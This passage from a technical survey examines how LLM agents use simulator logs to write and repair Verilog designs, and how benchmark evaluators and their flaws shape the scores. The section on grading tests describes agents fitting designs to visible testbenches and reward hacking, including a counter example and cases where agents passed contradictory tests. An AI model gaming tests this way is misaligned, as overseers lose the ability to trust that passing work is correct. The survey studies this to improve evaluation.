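| GPT-3.5 | Whole conversation | 26.7% | 36.1% |

The models did better when they saw only the latest round than when they saw the whole conversation, but by less than the paper suggests. It compares GPT-3.5's 66.7% with the latest round to 36.4% with the whole conversation, but the first figure is for 15 attempts and the second is for five. With five attempts each, the rates are 39.0% and 36.4%. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the extra text confused the models. The models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about how current agents handle a long history.

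The same experiment shows that compiler messages are easier to act on than simulator messages. With feedback from the latest round, GPT-3.5's compile failures fell from 33% to 5%, but its simulation failures rose from 41% to 58%. Much of the repaired code therefore compiled but still did the wrong thing. Compile errors include a line number, but the model has to trace a wrong value in simulation back to the line responsible.

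Blocklove and colleagues later tested whether feedback was better than generating more answers. Of four models, only GPT-4o, the most capable, consistently benefited from feedback. In the best case, it solved 5.8% more problems than the best result without feedback and cost 34.2% less. The usefulness of a log excerpt also depends on the testbench that produced it. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025), a survey, notes that AutoChip requires the user to supply a good testbench because those written by models were too poor.

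Other systems focused on one kind of message. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (2026) describes RTLFixer as using compiler feedback to repair code that fails to compile. It would have no compile errors to use on the wrapping counter, which compiles.

*VerilogCoder* (2024) gives the agent a tool for tracing a wrong output back through the design. The agent specifies the mismatched output and how many levels to trace. The tool parses the code into a syntax tree, finds the assignment to that output, and collects the signals on its right-hand side. It repeats this for those signals until it reaches the requested level. The agent receives the relevant code and a table of the signals' values over time.

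For example, suppose the counter's module also had an output `full`, defined as `count == 15`. A list of mismatches on `full` would show only that it was 0 when it should have been 1. Tracing back one level would add `count` to the table, where the agent would see it wrap.

In *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026) write that another system, MAGE, guides debugging with checkpoints that show signal values at the points of mismatch, but only for the outputs. They make a similar criticism of VerilogCoder, although its own paper describes tracing the signals behind an output as well.

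VeriRefine, a system by Kong and colleagues, condenses the simulation log into the verdict, the number of mismatches, the time of the first one, groups of similar mismatches and a few representative samples. The feedback also includes registers and other internal signals around the mismatch. A language model then classifies the agent's error as a misreading of the specification or a coding mistake, and the system redoes the corresponding step.

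With Claude Sonnet 4.6, two rounds of repair raised VeriRefine's share of correct designs from 82% to 94% on the second version of RTLLM, and from 91.7% to 98.1% on VerilogEval. Kong and colleagues did not run the same repairs with a raw log, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the digest. They also ran VerilogCoder on VerilogEval with the same model. It solved 155 of 156 problems using 30.5 million tokens, while VeriRefine solved 153 using 8.1 million. The two systems also plan and write code differently, so the difference in tokens can't be attributed to the digest alone.

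Better log excerpts can't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. On two of VeriRefine's unsolved problems, the pattern of mismatches hardly changed from one candidate to the next. Kong and colleagues attribute this to a consistent misreading of the required logic, which more rounds alone would not correct.

### Leaving the full log for the agent to search

An agent with a command line can choose which parts of the tool logs to read. Abi-Karam and Hao gave their agents only a Bash shell, so the agents ran the C++ compiler themselves and read its output directly. The open model gpt-oss-120b passed every stage, from parsing to synthesis, in more than 90% of single attempts. With ten attempts per design, it solved all 85 designs. Abi-Karam and Hao attribute these results to its ability to compile and test its own code, but they did not run the same agent without a compiler.

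Searching the log takes some skill. The counter's log doesn't contain the word "error", so an agent that searched for it would find nothing and might conclude that the simulation had passed. A search for "expected" would return all 924 mismatches, so the agent would have to ask for only the first few.

Seyoum and Mittur (2026), in *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, had one model improve the agent scaffold around another. The tasks were 12 failures from internal design-verification work at NVIDIA. In each, the agent had to find the function that caused the failure, which might be in the RTL, the testbench or a C++ model of the hardware. Several of the changes concerned how the agent read logs and code:

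- It could search only for text that it had already seen, which prevented invented search terms.
- It read files in limited portions instead of paging through them.
- It had to trace a failure from its source to the point of detection before answering.

The last rule addresses a common mistake in reading verification logs. The log lists the assertion or checker that detected the problem, and an agent may report that as the cause.

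With Kimi K3 as the agent's model, the original scaffold completed 34 of 60 attempts, and 17 were correct. One improved scaffold completed 58 attempts with 20 correct, and a later one completed all 60 with 21 correct. The new rules therefore helped the agent finish far more than they helped it find the right cause. Among completed attempts, the share that were correct fell from half to about a third. Even these gains may be overstated, because Seyoum and Mittur developed the scaffolds on the same 12 tasks used to test them.

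Their other experiment used 142 design and repair tasks from CVDP. The agent could use compiler and simulator messages, but never saw the output of the final functional checks. It produced 35.6% more passing designs with the improved scaffold than with the original. The improved scaffold changed several things at once, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the logs either.

### Three kinds of feedback in AIChipBench

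Wang and colleagues varied only the feedback. They used three AIChipBench tasks. Two involve building an accelerator for a small four-layer language model, with tests that run for one step in one task and eight in the other. The third involves adapting an existing accelerator to a 24-layer model. The public tests reported failures in one of three ways:

- **Output only:** the agent saw wrong outputs, such as the model's numerical scores.
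- **State flag:** the agent also learned that some stored value was wrong, but not which one.
- **State location:** the agent saw the first wrong stored value, its position in the model, and the value that the reference expected.

Each setting had 384 attempts, with four agents each attempting 32 versions of every task. For each version, the starting files, limits and final evaluator were the same in all three settings. The final evaluator checked stored values, whatever the agent had seen.

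| Feedback | Accepted designs | Acceptance rate | Total agent-hours | Hours per accepted design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 144 of 384 | 37.5% | 1,927 | 13.4 |
| State flag | 208 of 384 | 54.2% | 1,941 | 9.3 |
| State location | 295 of 384 | 76.8% | 1,932 | 6.5 |

Feedback that located the first wrong value doubled the number of accepted designs compared with output-only feedback. Total time hardly changed, so the time per accepted design halved. Agents also produced acceptable designs earlier. Halfway through the time limit, they had submitted 82 with this feedback, 67 with the flag and 52 with outputs alone.

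State-location feedback raised acceptance over output-only feedback for all four agents on all three tasks. The gains in these 12 combinations ranged from 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Of the 151 extra accepted designs, 64 came from adding the flag and 87 from adding the location. Both steps raised acceptance in every combination, but the evidence for each step separately is weaker. The interval excluded zero in seven combinations for adding the location and in only two for adding the flag.

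The table shows how many of the 128 attempts at each task succeeded.

| Task | Output only | State flag | State location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer model, one step | 62 | 77 | 103 |
| Four-layer model, eight steps | 33 | 53 | 91 |
| 24-layer model | 49 | 78 | 101 |

The eight-step task gained the most, probably in part because stored errors can reach the outputs several steps late, as with the faulty cache in the first section. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the number of steps may not fully explain the result.

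Output-only feedback also led agents to stop too soon. In that setting, they submitted 219 designs that passed every check they could see. Twenty of these failed the same public tests when the evaluator also compared stored values, and another 55 failed a later check. In one eight-step attempt, Sol 5.6 passed all 1,384 visible checks and submitted with almost an hour left. Its design then had six failures in the full public suite and one in the held-out suite. With a state flag, the agent would have known about the six before it submitted.

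### Finding a fault and repairing it

An agent can detect a fault, and even locate it, but fail to repair it. Wang and colleagues measured finding and repairing separately in attempts that contained a stored-value fault. They could do this only for the two settings whose logs cover stored values, because output-only logs don't show whether an agent has found such a fault.

| | State flag | State location |
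|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a stored-value fault | 169 | 166 |
| Agent found the fault | 142 (84%) | 151 (91%) |
| Median time to find it | 1.50 hours | 1.35 hours |
| Agent repaired the fault | 87 (51%) | 123 (74%) |
| Median time to repair it | 3.22 hours | 2.69 hours |

Times run from the start of the attempt and cover only the agents that succeeded at that step. The location made a small difference to finding the fault and a much larger one to repairing it. Of the agents that found the fault, 61% repaired it when given the flag and 81% when given the location. The larger effect on repair is surprising, because a location seems most useful for finding the fault. It may help with repair because the agent reruns the tests after each edit. If the agent has fixed one stored value but another is still wrong, the new location shows what changed, but the flag stays the same. Wang and colleagues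 do not test this explanation.

The benefit also varied between agents. Sol 5.6 repaired 43% of its faults with the flag and 77% with the location, while Fable 5.1 went from 59% to 68%.

On a very small design, state location may not matter at all. Wang and colleagues gave Sol 5.6 the same faulty cache, in a 143-line module, with each kind of feedback. With state location, the log showed that the cache held four entries at transaction 2 when it should have held two. With output-only feedback, the log showed the wrong scores at transaction 5. The agent made the same one-line repair both times, and the repaired designs passed the held-out tests. They ran each condition only once, but a module this short leaves few places to look for a fault. The reference designs for the full tasks have thousands of lines.

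Feedback on stored values can do little more to prevent many of the remaining failures. Of the 89 attempts that failed with state location, 43 reached a limit on time, tool calls or output. In 39 of those 43, there was no stored-value fault or the agent had already repaired it.

### The same tests with different excerpts

Adding up Wang and colleagues' results by agent shows how much a score depends on the excerpt. Each agent made 96 attempts per setting.

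| Agent | Output only | State flag | State location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 | 35 (36%) | 50 (52%) | 75 (78%) |
| Astra 6 | 37 (39%) | 51 (53%) | 74 (77%) |
| Opus 5.5 | 38 (40%) | 48 (50%) | 73 (76%) |
| Fable 5.1 | 34 (35%) | 59 (61%) | 73 (76%) |

Every agent's score roughly doubled from the first column to the last, a gain of 35 to 40 successful attempts. The agents differed from each other by at most four successes with output-only feedback and at most two with state location. One benchmark could therefore report 36% for one agent and another benchmark 76% for a second agent, even if both used the same tasks and final tests and differed only in the log excerpt they showed.

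The ranking also changes with the type of feedback. Opus 5.5 comes first with output-only feedback, Fable 5.1 with the flag, and Sol 5.6 with the location. Most of these leads are too small to mean much, but Fable 5.1's lead of eight with the flag is larger than any gap in the other two columns. Someone who tested only with the flag might conclude that Fable 5.1 was the best of the four at these tasks.

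More information can lower a model's score. Wang and colleagues cite ChipBench, a benchmark that gave models a faulty design with or without simulation waveforms. The waveforms improved the results of 8 models and lowered those of 13. A waveform contains many signals over many cycles, and the model has to work out which ones matter, whereas AIChipBench's state location identifies one wrong value. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this caused the difference in their results. But they suggest that an evaluator's documentation should describe the excerpt itself, including its length and which signals it contains, because "simulation feedback" could mean a waveform or a single wrong value.

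## What does a pass mean when the agent can repair against the grading tests?

An agent that sees the results of the grading tests can keep editing until it passes them. The final design may be correct, or it may only do what those tests check. NVIDIA's HORIZON system used this approach to reach a reported 100% on every hardware benchmark it attempted. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), who describe the system in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, are cautious about what its results mean.

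### How HORIZON reached 100%

A user gives HORIZON a document that states the goal, useful background knowledge, the tests to run and the rule for accepting a design. The system turns this into a project with runnable tests, and GPT-5.3 then works on it without human help:

```
repeat:
    the agent edits the files, using tools as needed
    run the benchmark's own tests
    if they pass:  save this version and stop
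    otherwise:     record the failure and give the agent the logs
```

An iteration is one round of this loop and can include many edits and tool calls. HORIZON records each attempt in Git, along with the test results.

HORIZON's acceptance rule requires only that a task meet the benchmark's own pass condition. On CVDP's stimulus tasks, which have a coverage threshold, average coverage rose from 86.5% after the first iteration to 97.9% when the last task passed. It stayed below 100% because HORIZON stops improving a test as soon as it passes.

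The table shows some of the results. HORIZON ended at 100% in every row.

| Suite or CVDP category | Pass rate after first iteration | Iterations to reach 100% | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | 86.2% | 2 | 2.0 |
| RTLLM | 78.0% | 2 | 1.3 |
| ChipBench | 20.0% | 5 | 2.8 |
| CVDP, assertions | 79.1% | 1 | 0.3 |
| CVDP, debugging | 25.7% | 13 | 8.8 |
| CVDP, checkers | 3.8% | 19 | 14.2 |
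| CVDP, code modification | 10.9% | 36 | 23.7 |
| CVDP, code completion | 3.2% | 82 | 56.0 |

Across all suites, the reported pass rate rose from 47.8% to 100%. The simple average of the twelve starting rates is 31.9%, so some suites must count more than others toward the overall rate.

The first-iteration figures are not pass@1. Yu, Deng and colleagues explain that the agent knows it will have more iterations, so it may leave exploration and debugging for later. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another repair system, the model Kimi K3 passed 52 of 94 CVDP code-completion tasks (55%) with its first draft. HORIZON used a different model, but its 3.2% is clearly a poor estimate of what a model can do in one attempt, so the rise from 3.2% to 100% overstates what the feedback added.

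The 100% for ChipBench also includes a task that HORIZON did not pass. Yu, Deng and colleagues traced the failure to a conflict between the task's specification and its test, and counted the task as resolved. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues removed two faulty ChipBench tasks before their runs, which is easier to defend because the decision can't depend on which tasks the agent failed.

Repair still made a large difference on ChipBench, whose tests compare a design with a reference on hand-picked cases and more than 1,000 random inputs. Without feedback, GPT-5.2 solved 26.3% of the tasks in single attempts and 37.4% when one success in ten independent attempts was enough (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, *ChipBench*, 2026). Even with ten attempts, it solved far fewer tasks than HORIZON did in five rounds with logs, although the models and scaffolds also differed.

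A final pass rate of 100% is a poor measure of how hard the tasks were, because HORIZON could continue for 82 iterations and a task counted as solved once any version had passed. The number of iterations and tokens used is a better measure. Yu, Deng and colleagues conclude that token use, not the final pass rate, most needs improvement.

### When hidden tests are no longer held out

CVDP hides its test code, but HORIZON ran the tests after every iteration and let the agent inspect the simulator messages, logs and failure traces. Tests are held out only if their results never return to the agent, so CVDP's tests were public tests in HORIZON's loop.

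A failed run can show the agent some of the correct outputs. A log line such as "edge 16: count = 0, expected 15" contains one, and many such lines can reveal most of the outputs the test checks. Yu, Deng and colleagues warn that an agent may adapt its code to the failures it has seen, to fixed test inputs or to quirks of the evaluator. A pass may then mean only that the design "satisfies the visible harness under the exposed traces".

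They also give the main argument for this set-up, which is that engineers debug from logs too. A designer whose circuit fails a test looks at the failing signals, changes the code and runs the test again. Without this information, an agent would work under conditions no engineer would accept and could hardly make long repairs.

There is good reason to give the agent detailed logs during repair, but the tests that produce those logs don't also have to decide the grade. Yu, Deng and colleagues propose giving the agent rich feedback while it works, then grading the final design with hidden random tests, an independent reference model, formal equivalence checks or a different simulator set-up. They point out that SWE-bench already runs its grading tests only after the agent has submitted its final patch.

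Several hardware benchmarks from 2026 use this separation. In *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), agents can run a public set of checks, while a hidden verifier rebuilds the design with clean scripts and tests it under conditions absent from those checks, including other bus widths, operands, delays and starting points for chip layout. Qian and colleagues withhold DVBench's mutants from the agent and grade the agent's testbench only after submission. AIChipBench gives agents detailed public feedback but never returns the results of its held-out suite.

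### One wrong design, three explanations

Suppose a public test resets the 4-bit counter once and then checks it after each of 20 clock edges. The agent's first version wraps round after 15, so the log reports a 0 at edge 16 where the test expected 15. The agent replaces the counting logic with this:

```verilog
reg [4:0] edges;
assign count = (edges > 5'd15) ? 4'd15 : edges[3:0];
always @(posedge clk)
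    if (reset) edges <= 5'd0;
    else       edges <= edges + 5'd1;
```

The five-bit register `edges` counts clock edges since the reset, and the output stays at 15 once `edges` passes 15. The design now passes the test, but `edges` wraps to 0 after 31, so the output drops back to 0 at edge 32.

If the agent chose five bits because it knew that the test ends at edge 20, this is deliberate exploitation, often called reward hacking. If it changed the code until the log showed no errors, without going back to the specification, it fitted the design to the test. If it meant to build a counter that stops for good and misjudged the width, the error is an honest mistake. The code and the test results are the same in all three cases. The design would fail a held-out test of 40 edges, but that failure wouldn't show why the agent wrote it.

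Research on software agents draws the same distinction. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies reward hacking in training and states that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones is not enough to establish it. In its programming experiment, a monitor looks for solutions that copy values from the visible tests or return fixed answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists branching on test names, sample inputs or expected strings as a sign of fitting to visible tests. It separately treats cases where the agent keeps or changes code because of what it expects the grader to do. Detecting this usually requires the agent's transcript as well as its code.

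An agent can get an undeserved pass without exploiting the verifier. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests a task asked for, but put them in a new file instead of the existing one the rubric required. The verifier passed it anyway. The paper attributes this pass to a weak verifier rather than to exploitation, because nothing in the transcript showed the agent targeting the weakness.

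### What happens when the testbench is wrong

A faulty testbench can reveal that an agent fitted its design to the tests, which a sound testbench would hide. If the specification says that a counter should stop at 15 but the testbench expects it to wrap, a correct counter fails. The agent can pass only by following the testbench instead of the specification.

In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) used this idea to test existing agents. They found that 26 problems in VerilogEval, RTLLM and ChipBench have defects that affect the grade. In nine, the testbench contradicts the prompt. In another nine, the testbench gives unreliable verdicts, for example by rejecting the reference design. The last eight have an ambiguous prompt and a testbench that accepts only one reading of it.

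They then ran MAGE, a multi-agent system for writing Verilog, on these problems and on 210 sound ones. In one condition MAGE could debug only with tests it wrote itself, and in the other it received feedback from the testbench that would grade it. The table shows how many problems it passed with two Gemini models.

| Problems | Gemini 3.8 Flash, hidden | Gemini 3.8 Flash, visible | Gemini 4 Argon, hidden | Gemini 4 Argon, visible |
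|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (210) | 203 | 209 | 202 | 210 |
| Contradictory (9) | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Unreliable (9) | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Ambiguous (8) | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

On the contradictory problems, the two models together went from one pass to 14. These passes are strong evidence that the designs were fitted to the testbench, because a design that followed the prompt would have failed. The effect also appeared with ACE-RTL, which, like MAGE, repairs designs using the grading testbench. It passed four of the nine problems with Flash and eight with Argon.

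With access to the testbench, MAGE passed 18 more problems with Flash and 20 more with Argon. In each case, 12 of the additional passes came from the 26 defective problems, which make up only 11% of the set. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from problems on which a pass is poor evidence of a correct design. MAGE already passed about 96% of the sound problems without access, so feedback had little room to help there.

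The passes on ambiguous problems are harder to judge. If a prompt doesn't specify whether a reset should act immediately or at the next clock edge, the agent can learn from the testbench which one the author wanted, as an engineer would. Even on a contradictory problem, an agent may reasonably decide that the testbench is more reliable than the prompt. The experiment shows that the designs followed the testbench, but not whether the agent noticed the conflict or tried to exploit it. A transcript might show this, and reporting the conflict to the user would be very different behavior from concealing it.

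Li and colleagues' own system turns the prompt into a formal contract and proves that each design meets it. Without access to the testbench, the system passed none of the contradictory problems and did about as well as MAGE on the sound ones. When the testbench's expected behaviour was added to the prompts, it passed six of the nine contradictory problems with each model. The proof only checks the design against the contract, so it can't correct a contract that has been adapted to the wrong test.

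### Wrong designs among those that passed

Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues checked ChipArc's passing designs, but HORIZON's have not had a comparable check. Like HORIZON, ChipArc repairs each design against CVDP's official tests and stops at the first pass. Its agents see limited excerpts of the test output, but not the testbench code or the reference design.

The researchers examined 448 designs that had passed and found that at least 31 (7%) were functionally wrong. They could compare only 216 of the 448 with the original code, the fixed version or a second passing design. These comparisons identified 28 of the 31 faulty designs, or 13% of the 216. A formal tool searched for inputs that made the outputs differ within 20 cycles of a reset. The researchers then reproduced each difference in simulation and checked it against the specification.

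Some of the errors were serious. One repair left the original bug in place, so a network receiver marked every valid packet as an error. Another design, a version of the Ibex processor, raised an error on many ordinary instructions for writing to memory.

A third design, a stopwatch, passed the official run by luck. The test uses random inputs, and when the researchers repeated it with 40 different seeds, the stopwatch failed 21 times. Repeated runs in a repair loop make a lucky pass more likely. If each run used a new seed and the design failed 21 times in 40, it would pass at least one of five runs with probability 1 − (21/40)⁵, or about 96%. A loop that stops at the first pass would probably accept the design, even if the agent changed nothing that mattered. Fixing the seed would remove these extra chances, but it would also let the agent fit its repairs to the same inputs each time.

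How many of the 31 errors come from repairing against the tests is unclear. In the largest group, 182 of the 286 passing designs passed on the first draft, before the agent had seen any test results, so any errors in those 182 can't be due to fitting to the results. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues don't say how many of the wrong designs were first drafts, so weak tests alone could explain many of them. When the researchers inserted small faults into passing designs, CVDP's tests caught only 74% of the faults that changed the design's behaviour.

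They also turned many of the errors into new tests and regraded three repair systems on 92 CVDP tasks. The average number of solved tasks fell from 88.7 to 87.3 for ChipArc, from 83.3 to 82.7 for ACE-RTL and from 80.7 to 79.7 for MAGE. The ranking stayed the same, but the new tests target ChipArc's mistakes and may miss mistakes that only the other systems make.

### Public and held-out results in AIChipBench

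AIChipBench measures the gap between public and held-out tests directly. Its held-out suite changes the model weights, inputs, resets and memory delays.

In the 1,888 attempts to build a correct accelerator, 148 designs passed every public test but failed final acceptance. Wang and colleagues attribute 115 of these failures to the held-out suite. The table gives the results for each agent's 472 attempts.

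| Agent | Passed all public tests | Accepted | Public passes later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 | 314 | 289 | 25 (8%) |
| Opus 5.5 | 303 | 264 | 39 (13%) |
| Astra 6 | 286 | 235 | 51 (18%) |
| Fable 5.1 | 261 | 228 | 33 (13%) |
| All | 1,164 | 1,016 | 148 (13%) |

Grading with the public tests alone would have ranked the agents in the same order, but Astra 6 would have led Fable 5.1 by 25 designs, compared with its lead of seven in accepted designs.

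The 148 designs show that the public tests were incomplete, but not that the agents exploited them. Wang and colleagues report the main cause of failure for 36 of these designs. Thirteen had faults in how modules worked together, 13 in stored values or the rules for exchanging data, and ten in arithmetic. These are ordinary hardware bugs, but a design fitted to the public tests could fail in the same ways.

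The evaluator can more clearly rule out tampering with protected files. Wang and colleagues give detailed results for five of the twelve tasks, and none of the 360 designs that agents submitted on those tasks failed the check for such changes. A design could still pass that check while storing the expected answers to the public tests. The held-out suite is better suited to catching this, because its new weights and inputs change the answers. When Wang and colleagues planted such a design, it passed the public suite and failed the held-out one.

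The gap shrank as agents received more information, whereas it should have grown if detailed logs encouraged fitting. Among designs that had passed every visible check in the previous section's feedback experiment, the final evaluator rejected 34% with output-only feedback, 17% (44 of 252) with the state flag and 6% (19 of 314) with the state location. Agents with output-only feedback had easier visible checks to pass, which explains part of their larger gap. The other two settings had the same visible checks as each other, so the fall from 17% to 6% is a fairer comparison. It supports the argument that agents, like engineers, need good logs.

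This result may not carry over to HORIZON. AIChipBench's public suites contain between 1,320 and 3,680 cases, and agents can query the reference for the correct outputs on other inputs. An agent would have difficulty fitting a design to so many cases without implementing the specification, but could do so much more easily with a short, fixed test.

### Testing accepted designs again

Held-out tests can miss faults too. Wang and colleagues tested 144 submitted designs, 69 of which the evaluator had accepted. They ran each design on eight new input sequences under four conditions, for 32 runs per design. The original tasks required correct results for 32 decoding steps, with the accelerator processing one token per step.

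Of the 69 accepted designs, 45 failed at least one run within those 32 steps, while the reference designs made no errors. Yet the accepted designs were correct in 2,123 of their 2,208 runs, or 96.2%. So many designs failed at least once because each had 32 chances to fail. If every run had the same independent 96.2% chance of success, a design would have about a 28% chance of completing all 32 correctly. About 20 designs would then have no failures, close to the 24 that Wang and colleagues found. Most of the 45 failing designs therefore worked nearly all the time, but an accelerator that occasionally computes the wrong result is not an exact implementation.

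| Condition | Failed runs out of 552 |
|---|---|
| New input only | 9 |
| Starting with data already in the cache | 19 |
| Reset after earlier use | 28 |
| Delayed memory responses | 29 |

The agents never received results from the held-out suite, so they can't have fitted their designs to it. They could have fitted them to the public tests, but few failures were due to new inputs alone, which suggests that the agents had not simply memorised answers. Most failures occurred when the circuit had to manage its stored values under less common conditions. This pattern is more consistent with honest but incomplete work than with exploitation of the public tests, although it can't establish which occurred in any single design.

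The new memory test was also harsher, with response delays of up to 256 cycles instead of the one to three in the original held-out suite. A correct design should tolerate both, as the references did, but the new failures don't mean that the original results were wrong under the original conditions. Wang and colleagues don't say how they chose the 144 designs, so the failure rate of 45 in 69 may not apply to all 1,016 accepted designs.

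In 17 of the 85 failed runs, only the persistent state was wrong. The outputs were correct for all 32 steps, so an evaluator that compared only outputs would have passed these runs. Five of the 45 failing designs failed only in this way. A longer output check can catch these failures, because a wrong stored value usually affects the output a few steps later. The output check still missed ten of the 85 runs at 35 steps but caught them all at 48.

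## How often is the evaluator itself wrong?

An evaluator can pass a wrong design, as happened with many of the regraded accelerators, or fail a correct one, often because the task's description conflicts with its testbench.

### Tasks that every model fails

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-BenchMT*, searched for flawed tasks in six sets from VerilogEval, RTLLM and CVDP. They ran several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and collected the tasks that every model failed. For each of these, a language-model agent compared the generated code with the reference, then checked the generated code against the task description. If the code matched the description, the agent looked for a conflict between the description and the testbench. Engineers verified every flaw the agent reported.

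| Set | Tasks that every model failed | Of these, flawed | Flawed share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval, descriptions written by a model | 13 of 143 | 11 | 7.7% |
| VerilogEval, descriptions written by people | 21 of 156 | 14 | 9.0% |
| VerilogEval, second version | 18 of 156 | 8 | 5.1% |
| RTLLM | 8 of 50 | 5 | 10.0% |
| CVDP, code completion | 11 of 94 | 4 | 4.3% |
| CVDP, code from a specification | 28 of 77 | 5 | 6.5% |

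Across the six sets, 47 of the 99 tasks that no model solved were flawed. The VerilogEval sets share many problems, so some flaws may appear more than once in this total. The flawed share varies from 11 of 13 in the first row to 5 of 28 in the last. When no model solves a task, someone therefore has to read it to find out whether it is hard or flawed.

The true number of flaws is probably higher, because the search covered only tasks that every model failed. If a description doesn't specify the type of reset, one model may happen to use the type that the testbench requires, which excludes the task from the search. The search also can't find tests that are too lenient, because they let incorrect designs pass.

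### What the flaws look like

Of the 47 flaws, 28 concern the circuit's behaviour, 13 a diagram and six the syntax.

The simplest syntax flaw is a description that omits a required name. The second version of VerilogEval requires every design to be called `TopModule`, but some descriptions don't say so. GPT-4o wrote correct logic for one of these problems, named the module `TopLevel`, and failed. The paper counts no syntax flaws in this set, so its categories are approximate. In a CVDP task about converting binary numbers to Gray code, the description includes a code template with a syntax error, and models tend to copy the error.

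A VerilogEval testbench may expect an output register to hold 0 from the start of the simulation, although the description doesn't mention an initial value. Some descriptions don't specify whether a reset is synchronous or asynchronous, so a model can guess wrong and fail if the testbench accepts only one of them. Others refer to smaller modules as if they already existed, but the benchmark doesn't supply them.

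The diagrams include Karnaugh maps, which are grids that give a circuit's output for each combination of inputs. In one VerilogEval problem, the map and the reference code number the same four input bits differently, one from 0 to 3 and the other from 1 to 4, so a design that follows the map's labels reads the wrong bits. Diagrams of state machines often leave out a few transitions, so the model has to invent them.

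### How scores change after repair

Wang, Liu and colleagues repaired the tasks by changing the descriptions to match the testbenches. This can make a task too easy, and some of the agent's proposed revisions copied code from the reference. A second agent therefore rejected revisions that gave away the answer or changed the basic meaning of the task.

| Set | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Claude's lead before | Claude's lead after |
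|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval, written by a model | 74.1% → 77.6% | 76.9% → 78.2% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| VerilogEval, written by people | 67.3% → 71.1% | 80.1% → 79.8% | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| VerilogEval, second version | 68.8% → 71.4% | 76.3% → 76.9% | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| RTLLM | 68.0% → 70.0% | 70.0% → 70.0% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| CVDP, code completion | 19.1% → 20.2% | 21.3% → 22.4% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| CVDP, code from a specification | 35.1% → 33.8% | 39.0% → 39.0% | 3.9 | 5.2 |

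GPT-4o's scores changed by −1.3 to +3.8 points. On RTLLM, it gained one task, which tied it with Claude. The larger leads shrank but did not disappear.

Repairing the tasks could not have lowered any model's score, because every model had already failed them. The two scores that fell must have done so because of other differences between the runs, such as random variation in the models' answers, and some of the rises may have the same cause. A lead of two or three points on a benchmark of this size is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

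Many of the repaired tasks remained difficult. Repairing 14 of the 156 tasks that have human-written descriptions could have raised a model's score by up to 9.0 points, but GPT-4o gained 3.8 points and Claude gained none.

### Tasks that no faithful design can pass

Flawed tasks matter more as agents improve because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Kong and colleagues examined the six of 206 problems in RTLLM and VerilogEval that their system, VeriRefine, didn't solve.

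| Problem | Why the design failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| `radix2_div` (RTLLM) | The testbench needs a signal called `res_ready`, which the description never mentions | Benchmark defect |
| `freq_divbyeven` (RTLLM) | The description gives a different module name and omits the required division factor | Benchmark defect |
| `Prob099` (VerilogEval) | The testbench connects two outputs that the reference module doesn't have, so the simulation never starts | Benchmark defect |
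| `serial2parallel` (RTLLM) | The description allows two timings for an output, but the testbench accepts only the later one | Ambiguous description |
| `Prob149` and `Prob153` (VerilogEval) | The system misread the required logic | Limit of the system |

None of the three RTLLM failures is good evidence of a weakness in VeriRefine. VerilogCoder solved 155 of the 156 VerilogEval problems with the same model. If `Prob099` fails for every submission, 155 was the highest possible score.

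Anyone can check these defects by reading the task files, which matters because researchers have an incentive to blame the benchmark when their own system fails. Kong and colleagues also ran the designs for `radix2_div` and `Prob099` on testbenches that a language model had generated from the descriptions alone, and both designs passed. This supports their diagnosis, although a model could misread a description the same way when writing the design and the test.

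An agent may still solve some of these tasks if it sees the grading logs, as with the contradictory problems that MAGE passed. For `freq_divbyeven`, an elaboration error would show the module name that the testbench expects.

### Equivalent designs with different verdicts

A testbench can also reject a correct design because of how the simulator runs the code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell buggy designs from correct ones. Its pipeline kept a pair of designs only if the reference passed its testbench and the buggy version failed. But on closer inspection, six "buggy" designs that had failed with few mismatches were functionally equivalent to their references.

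These six failed for three reasons. Some code contained an explicit delay, which changes when an output appears in simulation but has no counterpart in the circuit. Some had combinational blocks that run only when an input changes, and no input changed at time zero, so the first output was missing. In other cases, the reference took its starting values from an `initial` block that synthesis doesn't support.

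Such details can reverse an experiment's result. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* tested whether models repair code better when also given the specification. For one group of results, simulation and formal checking gave opposite answers, almost entirely because they treated resets and the first clock cycle differently. The paper therefore recommends that benchmarks state their rules for initial values, resets, the first cycle and unknown values, and report how many cases the checks could not decide.

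### Testing the evaluator first

Developers can find many of these errors before any agent runs, by submitting designs whose correct verdict they already know.

| Submission | Expected verdict | What a different verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reference design | Pass | A faulty test, tool or reference |
| Untouched starting files | Fail | Tests that don't check the requested work |
| Known-wrong designs | Fail | Missing test cases |
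| Different correct designs | Pass | Tests that depend on one implementation |
| The same design again | Same as before | Unstable time limits or random inputs |

The first two tests are both needed because an evaluator that passes everything would still accept the reference, and one that fails everything would still reject the starting files. HWE-Bench applies both by requiring each test to fail before the developers' fix and pass after it. Running the references also exposed the two faulty ChipBench tasks that Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues removed. In one, the reference and the checker were inconsistent, and in the other the testbench had a syntax error.

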